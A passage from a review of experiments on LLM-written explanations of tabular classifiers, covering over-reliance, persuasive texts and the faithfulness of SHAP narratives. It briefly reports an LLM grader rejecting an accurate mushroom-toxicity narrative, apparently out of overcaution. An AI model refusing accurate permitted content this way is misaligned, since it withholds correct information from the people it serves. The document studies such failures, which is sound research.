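In both columns, 30% of the auditor's objections are justified (6 out of 20, then 3 out of 10). Choosing cases to overrule at random would do equally well. The auditor helps only if they follow right decisions more often than wrong ones, so a good explanation would widen the gap between *a* and *b*.

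### Neutral, persuasive and propagandistic texts

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, by Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, tests for this effect in an experiment with 320 people recruited online. The hypotheses were registered in advance. GPT-4o predicted from a row of data whether a person in the US census earned more than a certain amount or whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. It was right on about three quarters of the census cases and two thirds of the student cases. It also explained each prediction, so the texts were self-explanations.

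A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw a text in one of three styles. GPT-4o wrote the neutral texts when prompted only to explain its prediction, the second group when prompted to use a persuasive style, and the third when prompted to use "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

The texts give some idea of why people might miss an error. One row described a 28-year-old manager with a degree and large capital gains, who worked only 28 hours a week. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than $108,000 a year. Her short hours are a reason to doubt the prediction, but the neutral text explained them away by suggesting that executives often get bonuses and stock options. The propagandistic text called the short hours "a strategic choice".

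The texts made no significant difference to accuracy (*p* = 0.44), but they affected reliance. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral text than without one. Reliance also rose with the persuasive texts, though not quite significantly. It fell back somewhat with the propaganda, perhaps because people didn't find it convincing.

Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at the cases GPT-4o had got right and wrong. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they had some ability to spot errors. With a text, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones, as in the worked example. This result is weaker evidence than the overall rise in reliance, because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

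The example may also explain why accuracy barely changed. When a classifier is right 70% of the time, following it five percentage points more often raises accuracy by only two points, which would be hard to detect with 80 people per style.

The researchers expected persuasive texts to damage calibration, meaning how closely people's confidence tracks their accuracy, but found no sign of this. People took longest to decide after reading the propagandistic texts. The timer started only once the whole text had appeared on the screen, so it missed much of the reading time, and the texts slowed people down more than the recorded times show. About 30% of participants were more accurate than GPT-4o when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral text, compared with about 23% for the other two styles, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

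The experiment had no SHAP condition, so it can't show whether SHAP values would have done better or worse than the texts. It also had no placebo explanation, so the rise in reliance may have come from GPT-4o's reasons or just from having a paragraph on the screen.

### A chatbot for loan decisions

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) came closer to comparing SHAP with a language model's text. Its 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, each described by 11 features. They first decided alone, then could change their decision after seeing advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time.

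The control group got only the advice. A second group could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a SHAP chart and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the advice. Two groups got these explanations from a scripted chatbot with buttons. The last group got them from a GPT-4 chatbot, which answered typed questions and rephrased the explanations. The second scripted chatbot also steered people back to the features they had relied on at first. The table leaves it out, but its results were similar to those of the first.

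| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Wrong advice overruled (calculated) | 30% | 15% | 13% | 7% |
| Average time for the whole study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

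The fourth row isn't in the paper, but it can be calculated from the first two. If 70% of the advice is right, only one rate of overruling wrong advice fits both averages. People using the GPT-4 chatbot caught about half as many errors as people using the dashboard, but they were barely more likely to follow right advice (87% versus 86%, by the same calculation).

Accuracy differed little between the groups, and none of the differences was significant. But all the groups with explanations were significantly worse than the control group at keeping a correct answer (third row), and the GPT-4 group was also significantly worse than the dashboard group. The dashboard also did harm, so a bank that replaced a chatbot with SHAP charts and other standard explanations might still catch fewer errors than one that gave its auditors only the advice.

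The GPT-4 group also knew less about the system. After each decision, participants named the three features that had mattered most to them, and He and colleagues compared these with the SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the groups with other interfaces. This result weighs somewhat against the comprehension gains from SHAP narratives in the XAIstories survey, although participants there answered questions about the classifier rather than naming the features they had used themselves.

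Individual scores are very rough because each participant saw only about three pieces of wrong advice, and the third row counts only those where they had been right at first. The GPT-4 chatbot was a follow-up outside the preregistration. SHAP was only one of five explanations in the dashboard, and the chatbot drew on the same five, so the study compares two ways of delivering a mixture of explanations, not SHAP values with a SHAP narrative. As of late 2026, no human experiment seems to have made that comparison on an error-finding task with tabular data.

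### SHAP values with and without a narrative

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen and colleagues ran five experiments that isolated the effect of adding a narrative to SHAP values, but the participants were two LLM judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people. The judges assessed forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use.

A set of decision trees made the forecasts from nine features: consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a SHAP narrative for each of 60 weeks, using the methods that had earned high ratings in the team's earlier study of 660 texts. The same two models then acted as judges. The table shows their results when they had the SHAP values with and without the narrative.

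| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Say how large the forecast's error is (four ranges) | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. The same, with a placebo as a further control | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| 3. Say how the forecast would move if three features changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Say how large the error is, after five examples with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| 5. Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
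| 5. Recognise a forecast from manipulated data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four experiments was significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that good texts don't improve performance, but the experiments on the size of the error are a poor test of this. The error was between 5% and 15% for 29 of the 60 forecasts, so a judge that always chose this range would have been right 48% of the time. The two judges' combined accuracy was no higher than that under any condition in the first two experiments. They showed little sign of being able to do the task, so we can't learn much from the narrative's failure to help them.

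The results also vary for no obvious reason. The first two experiments used the same task, forecasts, narratives and judges, yet accuracy with the narrative was 39.2% in one and 47.9% in the other. This 8.7-point gap is larger than the difference the narrative made in any of the first four experiments.

In the second experiment, the placebo was a narrative written about a different week, so a judge assessing a forecast for June might read about a cold January. Judges were 45.8% accurate with the placebo, about the same as with the real narrative or with none. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real one.

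Lukassen and colleagues take this as evidence that the presence of text, rather than its content, made the judges more confident. They compare it to a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which people trying to jump a photocopier queue often succeeded with an empty reason, such as needing to make copies. The comparison is plausible, but the evidence is not very strong. The placebo's effect on confidence narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.051), and the small difference between the placebo and the real narrative doesn't rule out a modest effect of content. In the first experiment, adding the narrative to the SHAP values and the model's accuracy figures didn't raise confidence significantly either.

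The fraud analysts in the previous section disliked their placebo explanations but decided about as accurately with them as with SHAP values. So even an unconvincing placebo can show that the real explanation isn't helping.

The fifth experiment is the most relevant to an audit, because the judges had to detect faulty data. The researchers changed the record of past consumption so that consumption appeared low in cold weeks and high in warm ones. They then reran the forecasting model and SHAP and had the language models write new narratives. The forecasts, SHAP values and narratives were therefore all consistent with the faulty data, as they would be if a bank had recorded another customer's missed payments under an applicant's name. The judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable.

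The judges flagged 30% of the forecasts from manipulated data when they had no narrative, but only 15% when they had one, a significant drop. On normal forecasts, the narrative made them slightly more accurate, and the difference between the two effects was also significant. The narrative made the judges more likely to call both kinds of forecast reliable. If 5% of a company's forecasts came from faulty data, adding narratives would raise the judges' overall accuracy from about 92% to 94% but halve the number of faulty forecasts they caught.

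The narratives described the misleading SHAP values as if they made sense. Language models contain the information that people use more electricity in winter, so the narratives could have pointed out that the figures were strange for the season. Lukassen and colleagues aren't sure whether the models failed to detect the problem or whether a prompt centred on SHAP values made them less likely to mention it. If it was the prompt, a different one might help.

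We don't know whether people would be misled in the same way. The previous sections gave reasons to doubt that LLM judges respond as people do, and these judges missed 70% of the faults even without a narrative. Someone who pays a heating bill might notice immediately that the January figures were too low. But Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent writing sways people more than it sways language models, in which case the harm to people would be greater.

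### Would better texts or other readers change the result?

In the loan study, people who saw only the advice were right 62% of the time, which left plenty of room to improve. The objection that the tasks in these experiments were too easy for explanations to matter therefore doesn't fit that study. Whether an explanation makes the advice easier to check seems to matter more than how easy the task is.

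*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested this with mazes in which an AI system proposed a route that sometimes went through a wall. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made the illegal step easy to see. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced over-reliance across five studies with 731 people, but only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

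The best result for a language model's text fits this account. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, along with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right 60% of the time. When ChatGPT-5 was wrong, people rejected its answer and found the right one 27.5% of the time if they saw only the answer, and 47.5% of the time if they also saw its explanation. When it was right, they followed its answer 62.5% of the time without the explanation and 89.2% with it. The explanation therefore helped people with both right and wrong answers, as an auditor would want.

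Each group had only 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers, so the improvement amounts to 38 corrected errors instead of 22. The paper also reports the same test statistic for error recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake and makes it hard to tell how certain the gain in error recovery is. But the gain is large, and it shows that text from a language model doesn't always encourage over-reliance.

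Results differed on the same team's visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. People corrected 16.2% of wrong answers when they saw an explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lowest rate of any format, and 37.5% when they saw the probability a model had assigned to each option. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance, and the formats used answers from different models. The results probably differed because an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words, and the question contains everything needed to check the explanation, so a reader who follows ChatGPT-5's reasoning step by step can find the mistake.

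Most decisions on tabular data are harder to check this way, because neither the row nor a correct account of the classifier's reasons shows whether, for example, a loan applicant would repay. Unjustified reasons should be easier to spot than wrong decisions, as with SHAP values. None of the human experiments in this section planted an unjustified reason and counted how many people found it, so written explanations might be more useful for finding unjustified reasons than for finding wrong decisions.

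A second reply is that the texts were weak. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested texts that probably were weak. They asked GPT-4 to explain a classifier's predictions of income and reoffending, with a short paragraph for each feature. GPT-4 had no information about the classifier, so the texts were ungrounded. They also told GPT-4 in the prompt that the study aimed to increase people's trust in AI advice. Among 284 people, the texts made no significant difference to accuracy or over-reliance, whether participants saw them all at once or one at a time.

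Weak texts can't account for every disappointing result, though. The GPT-4 chatbot in the loan study could use SHAP and four other methods, and Lukassen and colleagues used a procedure that had earned high ratings. The texts in all these studies shared a different weakness, because the researchers asked the language model to explain why the prediction made sense and never asked it what might be wrong.

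The models were also old. Marusich and colleagues used GPT-4o, and newer models had appeared by the time they finished collecting data. They gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found broadly similar patterns in the tone and persuasiveness of the texts, so they don't expect much change in people's decisions. But a newer model might help more by pointing out unusual details, such as a manager working only 28 hours a week or January electricity use that is too low, than by changing the tone. The LSAT result gives some reason for hope, though better writing could also make a wrong prediction more convincing. Settling this would require an experiment with current models and real readers.

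Most of the participants were online workers with no training in auditing. Li and colleagues paid $1.20 for the task and entered people who scored above 85% in a raffle for a $1 bonus. Practice alone may not be enough, since Marusich and colleagues' participants got feedback on every case and still relied more on the predictions when they had a text. In all these studies, though, people made decisions with a machine's help, and an auditor whose job is to find the machine's mistakes may read the same text more suspiciously.

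### Ways to reduce over-reliance

A warning is the simplest and most convincing remedy for faulty or unusual inputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018), discussed in the first section, tested one with 800 people who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Two of the apartments were invented and very odd, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

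Without a warning, people who could see how the model worked stayed closer to its inflated prices than people who couldn't. The other half of the participants saw a red warning above each odd apartment that it had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved significantly further from the model's price, and seeing how the model worked no longer did significant harm. This supports the researchers' suspicion that information overload had caused the harm.

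Lukassen and colleagues similarly recommend that written explanations come with a separate signal, shown before the text, when the input is unusual. A bank could generate this signal by comparing each application with the range of applications in its training data. The signal would not depend on a language model detecting anything, and a fluent paragraph couldn't hide it. But it would miss errors that look ordinary, such as three missed payments copied from another customer's file. The researchers in the apartment study also knew which two cases were odd, and showed no false warnings. An automatic check would produce some, and auditors might learn to ignore it.

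Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. Such measures, called cognitive forcing functions, include having people commit to an answer first or asking them why the advice might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews studies in which these measures reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people found the stricter measures less pleasant to use, so an employer who chose a system by its satisfaction ratings would probably reject them.

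Having people decide before they see the AI's advice does not always keep them from following bad advice. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations. In the loan study, everyone decided first, but those who used the GPT-4 chatbot still gave up most of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

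Cohen and colleagues traced the process in a smaller experiment with 27 people and visual puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI system's answer, but the explanation didn't improve it further (48.8%). Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. Answering first therefore gives auditors something to compare with the classifier's decision, but it doesn't stop an explanation from making them more confident without improving their accuracy. Recording that first answer would still be useful, because an employer could then check how often auditors abandon a correct judgement after reading a text.

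A language model can also write an explanation for the opposite answer. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people sorted 20 reviews with help from a model that was wrong about eight of them. Some saw only an explanation supporting the model's answer, and others also saw one for the opposite answer. The second group followed wrong predictions significantly less often, and their accuracy was not significantly lower. They also followed the model less overall, so some of the benefit may have come from trusting it a little less in general. In the worked example, that would mean moving from the right-hand column back to the left, which catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

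*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond when models disagree about tabular data. Participants predicted income, reoffending or the outcome of speed dates, then saw advice from one, three or five small decision trees. GPT-4o explained each tree's prediction from its top three SHAP values. People relied too much on the advice when most of the trees agreed. A single dissenting tree reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. Small panels led to better accuracy than a single tree, but larger ones brought no further improvement. Every participant saw texts, so the study can't show what the texts contributed, but it suggests that a bank could show an auditor one dissenting SHAP narrative from a second classifier. The auditor would have more reason to take this dissent seriously than an argument a language model was told to write,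 because it comes from a real prediction.

Li and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which paragraphs each person saw. It estimated the best decision by combining the classifier's prediction with an estimate of what a person would have decided alone, then picked the paragraphs most likely to lead the reader to that decision. In the income task, 51% of the selected paragraphs supported the classifier's prediction when it was right, compared with 21% when it was wrong.

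With this selection, people over-relied significantly less than they did with the prediction alone, with all the texts, or with texts in random order. The improvement remained when the researchers gave everyone the same number of texts, so it didn't come just from having less to read. In the reoffending task, people's answers matched wrong predictions less often than the answers of people who hadn't seen the predictions.

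This is the best evidence that ungrounded text can help people reject wrong decisions on tabular data. However, the algorithm had already estimated which predictions were wrong and used the texts to persuade the reader. An auditor who relies on such texts is no longer an independent check on the algorithm, and Li and colleagues warn that the same method could steer people towards unfair decisions. A bank with such an estimate could instead give the auditor a list of the cases most worth checking.

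## Does the text say truthfully what the classifier did?

A SHAP narrative is false if the language model misreports the SHAP values, and misleading if the SHAP values misdescribe the classifier. Most researchers check only whether the text matches the SHAP values. It usually matches fairly well, especially when a program checks each draft. Ungrounded texts do little better than chance at naming the features a classifier relied on. It is less clear how often self-explanations are true, because the studies used small language models and an imperfect test.

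### Checking a narrative against its SHAP values

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) introduced a method that later studies adopted. One language model writes the narrative. Another reads it without seeing the SHAP values and records each mentioned feature's importance rank, sign (whether it raised or lowered the output), value, and any reason given for its effect. A simple program then compares the rank, sign and value with the data in the first model's prompt.

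Suppose a language model wrote this about the refused loan:

> The predicted risk is high mainly because of the applicant's postcode. Two missed payments also raised it, since they suggest trouble with existing debts.

The second language model would produce these notes, and the program would find the errors in brackets:

| | Rank | Sign | Value | Added reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 1 (should be 2) | Raises risk | Not given | None |
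| Missed payments | 2 (should be 1) | Raises risk | 2 (should be 3) | Trouble with existing debts |

The score for each column is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{entries that match the data}}{\text{entries the narrative gives}}$$

This text scores 0 out of 2 for rank, 2 out of 2 for sign and 0 out of 1 for value. Rank scores look worse than they should because swapping two features counts as two errors.

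The researchers tested the checker on 60 narratives written from shuffled SHAP values, and it flagged all of them. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives that they had written by hand from the correct values. Seven of those eight contained a real mistake or an ambiguous phrase. Shuffling usually causes several errors at once, though, so a single error might be harder to catch.

They then compared four language models on data about football matches, German loans and Portuguese students. Each narrative covered the four features with the largest SHAP values. The table shows the range over four runs. Its last column comes from a further test, described below.

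| Written by | Rank | Sign | Value | Reversed signs "corrected" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.29–0.31 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.82–0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.88–0.91 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Mistral Large | 0.84–0.87 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.15–0.18 |
| The researchers | 0.94–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.93–0.95 | – |

These 2024 models were about as accurate as the researchers, and they copied feature values more reliably. But with four features per narrative, even a sign accuracy of 0.98 means that about one narrative in 13 gives a feature the wrong direction. Sign accuracy fell to between 0.77 and 0.92 with a shorter prompt that left out the instruction to pay attention to rank and sign.

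### Strange reasons are the likeliest to be misreported

For the last column, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order of the top four features and flipped their signs before giving them to the language models. A model might then have to explain why scoring five goals had lowered a team's chance of an award. A faithful narrative would give the flipped sign even when it seemed odd, but the models gave the original sign for 15% to 31% of the features, compared with about 4% expected from their normal error rate. In the student data, they did this most often for the number of past failures, which is hard to present as an advantage.

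This should worry an auditor looking for unjustified reasons. If a classifier treated missed payments as a point in the applicant's favour, a "corrected" narrative would hide it. The average accuracy comes mostly from predictions with sensible reasons, so it overstates how reliable narratives are in the cases that matter most for an audit. In the electricity experiment with manipulated records, by contrast, the narratives repeated strange SHAP values as if they made sense, so they didn't warn the reader either.

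The test was extreme because it flipped all four signs at once, but the same thing has happened with real SHAP values. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a student for whom a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the narrative presented it as a disadvantage.

### Added reasons and missing features

The checker can't test a phrase such as "because they suggest trouble with existing debts" when it refers to missed payments. The classifier has only a number for missed payments, and the SHAP values don't show why that number predicts default. Some prompts include a request for such reasons, as in XAIstories, where the prompt included a request for a plausible story.

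Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to catch unreasonable ones with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a sentence. If the sentence has *N* tokens (words or parts of words) and the model gives them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

"Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers rewrote 47 added reasons by hand to make them less sensible, perplexity rose for 42 of them. But when four language models wrote narratives from the reversed SHAP values, perplexity didn't rise consistently, and it fell for two of the models. The models had probably written plausible-sounding reasons for implausible claims. Perplexity was also uninformative for He and Martens, who dropped it. Even a sensible reason can mislead readers if they take it to mean that the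 classifier used the applicant's debts.

Omissions need a separate measure, because the accuracy scores cover only the features a narrative mentions. A text about the loan that left out the postcode could still score 100% on rank, sign and value. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report a coverage score, which is roughly the share of the total SHAP values belonging to the features mentioned. Their narratives about heart patients averaged 0.942. A loan narrative that mentioned only the missed payments would get 0.19 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.59.

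Even 0.942 may be too low for an audit, because the missing 6% would be about two of the loan applicant's 32 percentage points, which could change the decision in a case near the threshold.

### Checking drafts before anyone reads them

A company could run these checks automatically and withhold any narrative that fails. Zytek and colleagues designed the Grader in their *Explingo* system, which is GPT-4o with a special prompt, partly for this purpose. If a narrative scores badly, the user sees an ordinary SHAP chart instead. They tested the Grader on 50 narratives, some with known faults. Its accuracy ratings matched the human labels 96% of the time. It caught 15 of 16 inaccurate narratives and wrongly rejected one of 34 accurate ones. With earlier versions of the prompt, the Grader often missed a wrong sign if the numbers were right, so the researchers added an instruction to check the direction.

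The narratives were most accurate when they matched the desired style least. With no examples to imitate, GPT-4o's texts got full marks for accuracy but only 2.5 out of 4 for style. With three handwritten examples in the prompt, the style score rose to 3.7, but the share of texts that the Grader accepted as accurate fell to 78%. These figures are rough because the paper's averages by dataset don't quite match its overall averages.

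Some of the rejections were errors by the Grader. It rejected a text stating that a mushroom's lack of odour made it more likely to be poisonous, although this matched the SHAP value. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o was being cautious about a dangerous topic. In another dataset, about malicious PDF files, the Grader rejected every narrative written with the best-scoring prompts. The researchers suggest that phrases such as "the larger file size" caused these rejections, because the Grader had no information about typical sizes. But GPT-4o had none either when it wrote the narratives. It copied the phrasing from the examples, so the rejections were arguably correct.

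He and Martens also had language models correct their own drafts. They started with 100 narratives by DeepSeek-V3 about football, loans, students, diabetes and strokes, choosing the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. About 30 contained at least one error in rank, sign or value. A checker like the one above then listed the errors, and a language model rewrote the text. The table shows how many faulty narratives remained when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did all the checking and rewriting.

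| Feedback on each draft | At the start | After one rewrite | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which entries are wrong | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Also how to fix them, from fixed rules | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Also how to fix them, from a language model | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Fixes from rules, plus advice on style | 30 | 22 | 25 |
| Fixes from a language model, plus advice on style | 30 | 20 | 28 |

With the simplest feedback, the system removed 90% of the faulty narratives, and no wrong signs remained. With the same feedback, GPT-5 left six faulty narratives and the older Llama 3.3 70B left 23. Weaker models generally needed explicit instructions on how to fix each error.

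Advice on style nearly cancelled the benefit. A language model that checked only for awkward transitions and lapses in logic would suggest grouping similar features, which changed their apparent rank, or reversing a feature's stated effect to match common sense. People and LLM judges give higher ratings to text that flows well, so a company that chose its narratives by ratings could end up with less accurate ones.

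The count of three is uncertain because the same checker guided the rewriting and scored the result. The researchers read the flagged narratives and found that some were false alarms, often caused by vague words. In a text about a football team, for instance, it was hard to tell whether a feature that "slightly" improved the odds ranked above one that gave a "minor" boost. But they didn't read the narratives that passed, so they may have missed some errors. Part of the improvement came from plainer wording, such as "the second most impactful factor", which is easier for a program to read and probably for a person too.

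The classifier in Pratama and Tseng's *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) predicts defaults from 32,581 loan applications. They gave a language model the four most important features with the sign of each one's effect, along with the applicant's details and other information about the classifier, and asked for two or three sentences. In the case they report, the text reversed the direction of three of the four features. The language model, Microsoft's phi-2, has only 2.7 billion parameters and was old by 2026, so a single failure gives little idea of how often a current model would do this. But the researchers chose it because small models are cheap to run on every application. They conclude that a careful prompt isn't enough and that someone has to check the finished text.

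Newer models still make errors, sometimes more often for one social group than another. In November 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues reported testing five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, on 400 people whom a classifier had turned down for credit, a promotion or a place at law school, or had assigned to remedial classes. The models sometimes made plausible but false statements about particular feature values. Social groups in which those values were more common got less accurate explanations. A more faithful model removed this disparity. An auditor who samples narratives at random could therefore find a low error rate overall and miss a higher one among, say, older applicants.

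### Can a language model guess the classifier's reasons?

An ungrounded text is truthful only when the language model correctly guesses what the classifier did. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 39,239 loans from LendingClub. They trained two classifiers on 24 features: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and XGBoost, a large collection of decision trees. They then tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 of the loans.

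In the study's "translator" part, the language models received a list of features in order of importance and returned it in the same order. They made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, changing "past 2 years" to "past 2 months" in a feature's name. Because they only copied a list, without writing sentences or stating the direction of any feature's effect, they had no chance to make the errors that narratives contain. The result therefore doesn't show that language models translate SHAP values faithfully in narratives, though it is sometimes taken as evidence that they do.

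In the other part, the models got the applicant's details and the predicted risk, and had to name the four features that had contributed most. The table shows the average share of their choices that were among the true top four, matched by name and ignoring order. Choosing at random would give 16.7%.

| | XGBoost | XGBoost, with two examples | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, with two examples |
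|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 21.4% | 38.3% | 19.9% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.3% | 32.1% | 6.4% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.2% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 18.2% |

Without examples, the language models scored close to chance, and clearly below it in three of the six combinations. They never named all four features in almost 3,000 attempts. The below-chance scores must have come from consistent assumptions about what matters to lenders that didn't fit the classifier.

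The examples were two other applicants with their true top four features. They helped more with the logistic regression than with XGBoost, probably because the logistic regression gives each feature the same weight for every applicant, so what a language model learns from one case applies to the next. In XGBoost, a feature's effect can depend on the other features.

A bank that wants to explain its classifier's decisions therefore can't rely on a language model to find the reasons. Geng and colleagues likewise recommend using language models only to word reasons that come from another method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about a year old by late 2026 and the other two models were older, but even a better model couldn't identify, from one applicant's details and predicted risk, which of many possible classifiers had produced the prediction.

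### Does a language model know what moves its own predictions?

Two studies from late 2025 checked self-explanations against SHAP values calculated for the language models themselves.

In their LendingClub study, AlMarri and colleagues asked three small open models whether each feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. They looked closely at two features. All three models gave a negative effect for the debt-to-income ratio, meaning that more debt makes repayment less likely. The SHAP values matched this for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but high ratios had positive SHAP values for Gemma-2-9B, so its explanation seemed to be wrong. For the loan's sub-grade, a measure of credit quality from A1 to G5, all three explanations matched the SHAP values.

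AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, extended the test to 47 numerical features from three datasets: bankruptcies of Polish companies, loan repayments, and financial workers in Hong Kong whose licences might expire. For each feature, they measured the correlation between its values and its SHAP values across 250 rows. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as a positive effect, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. The table shows how often the language model's own answer matched this classification, averaged over the three datasets.

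| | Direction only | Direction with a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%. Asking for a rationale raised Gemma's total from 23 correct features to 27, a small gain. Agreement fell in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, although the paper calls the improvement consistent.

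The researchers suspect that the models answered from associations with the features' names. Words such as "cash", "profit" and "liabilities" sound good or bad regardless of how the model uses the numbers. The prompt makes this likely, because it contained only the feature's name and the task. The models described how a feature would generally affect the prediction, without data from a particular case. An auditor reading a self-explanation wants to know why a particular applicant was refused, and the study didn't test that.

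The wording of the question may also have caused some of the disagreement. In the bankruptcy data, the "positive" class was bankruptcy. A language model asked about the impact of profit could answer "positive" because profit is good for a company, and the researchers would count this as a claim that profit leads to bankruptcy. In their two illustrations, from Qwen and Mistral, the model answered "positive" for its most important bankruptcy feature, while the SHAP values were strongly negative. Qwen agreed with its SHAP values on only three of the 20 bankruptcy features, well below chance, which looks more like a misunderstanding of the question than ignorance. Gemma agreed on up to 13, so the question didn't confuse every model.

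The researchers suggest replacing the names with neutral labels such as *f*₁ and *f*₂ to reduce the effect of associations. This would be a useful experiment, but it would probably also change the predictions, because a language model with no training on the dataset has little besides the names to base them on.

Llama and Qwen also ranked the licence cases worse than chance, so there was little in those predictions to explain. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none has more than nine billion parameters. As of late 2026, there seems to be no similar test of a frontier model on tabular data, so Gemma's 57.2% shouldn't be quoted as the accuracy of self-explanations in general.

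### When a true text disagrees with SHAP

SHAP values follow a particular convention for dividing up a prediction, and a text can be true without following it. The sentence "Without the postcode, the predicted risk would have been 46%, and the bank would have approved the loan" is true of the example. But a program that compared the implied drop of 16 percentage points with the postcode's SHAP value of 13 would report an error.

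Correlated features make it harder to check a text against SHAP values. Suppose the bank has added the column for the nearest branch, and SHAP splits the postcode's credit between the two columns. A text that gave "where the applicant lives" as one reason would describe the situation better than either column's SHAP value, but it would fail a check that looks for the names and ranks in the SHAP table.

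Real loan data contain many such pairs. LendingClub's sub-grades subdivide its grades, so the sub-grade column contains everything in the grade column. AlMarri and colleagues found that LightGBM, a classifier made of decision trees, had an average importance of 0.062 for sub-grade and 0.013 for grade, while Gemma had 0.046 for sub-grade and 0.079 for grade. The two models seem to rank the features differently, though both rely heavily on the lender's own grading. In Geng and colleagues' data, the bottom and top of an applicant's credit score range are separate features, often only four points apart. If both are in the top four and a language model names just one, it gets no credit for the other, even though the two are nearly identical. Ungrounded texts therefore probably perform somewhat better than the table suggests, though still poorly.

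SHAP values also depend on how software estimates them. For language models, AlMarri and colleagues replaced missing features with values from five typical rows and averaged over only four orders of adding features, to limit how often they had to run the models. They acknowledge that other choices could give different results. *TabSHAP* (2026) points out that many methods hide one token at a time. An entry such as "Age: 50" consists of several tokens, and hiding only part of it leaves something that isn't a sensible value for any feature. *TabSHAP* therefore hides the whole entry.

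Explanation methods also disagree with each other. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but the order matched only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Even the overlap is modest, since two random choices of ten from the 17 columns would share about six. A narrative that accurately reported one method's ranking would often contradict the other's.

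Their other evidence that SHAP is unstable is weaker. The SHAP value for income was positive for about half of the applicants and negative for the rest, which they liken to a coin flip. But SHAP measures from an average. Even if a classifier always favored higher income, the SHAP values for income would have opposite signs for people above and below the average, and would be correct for both.

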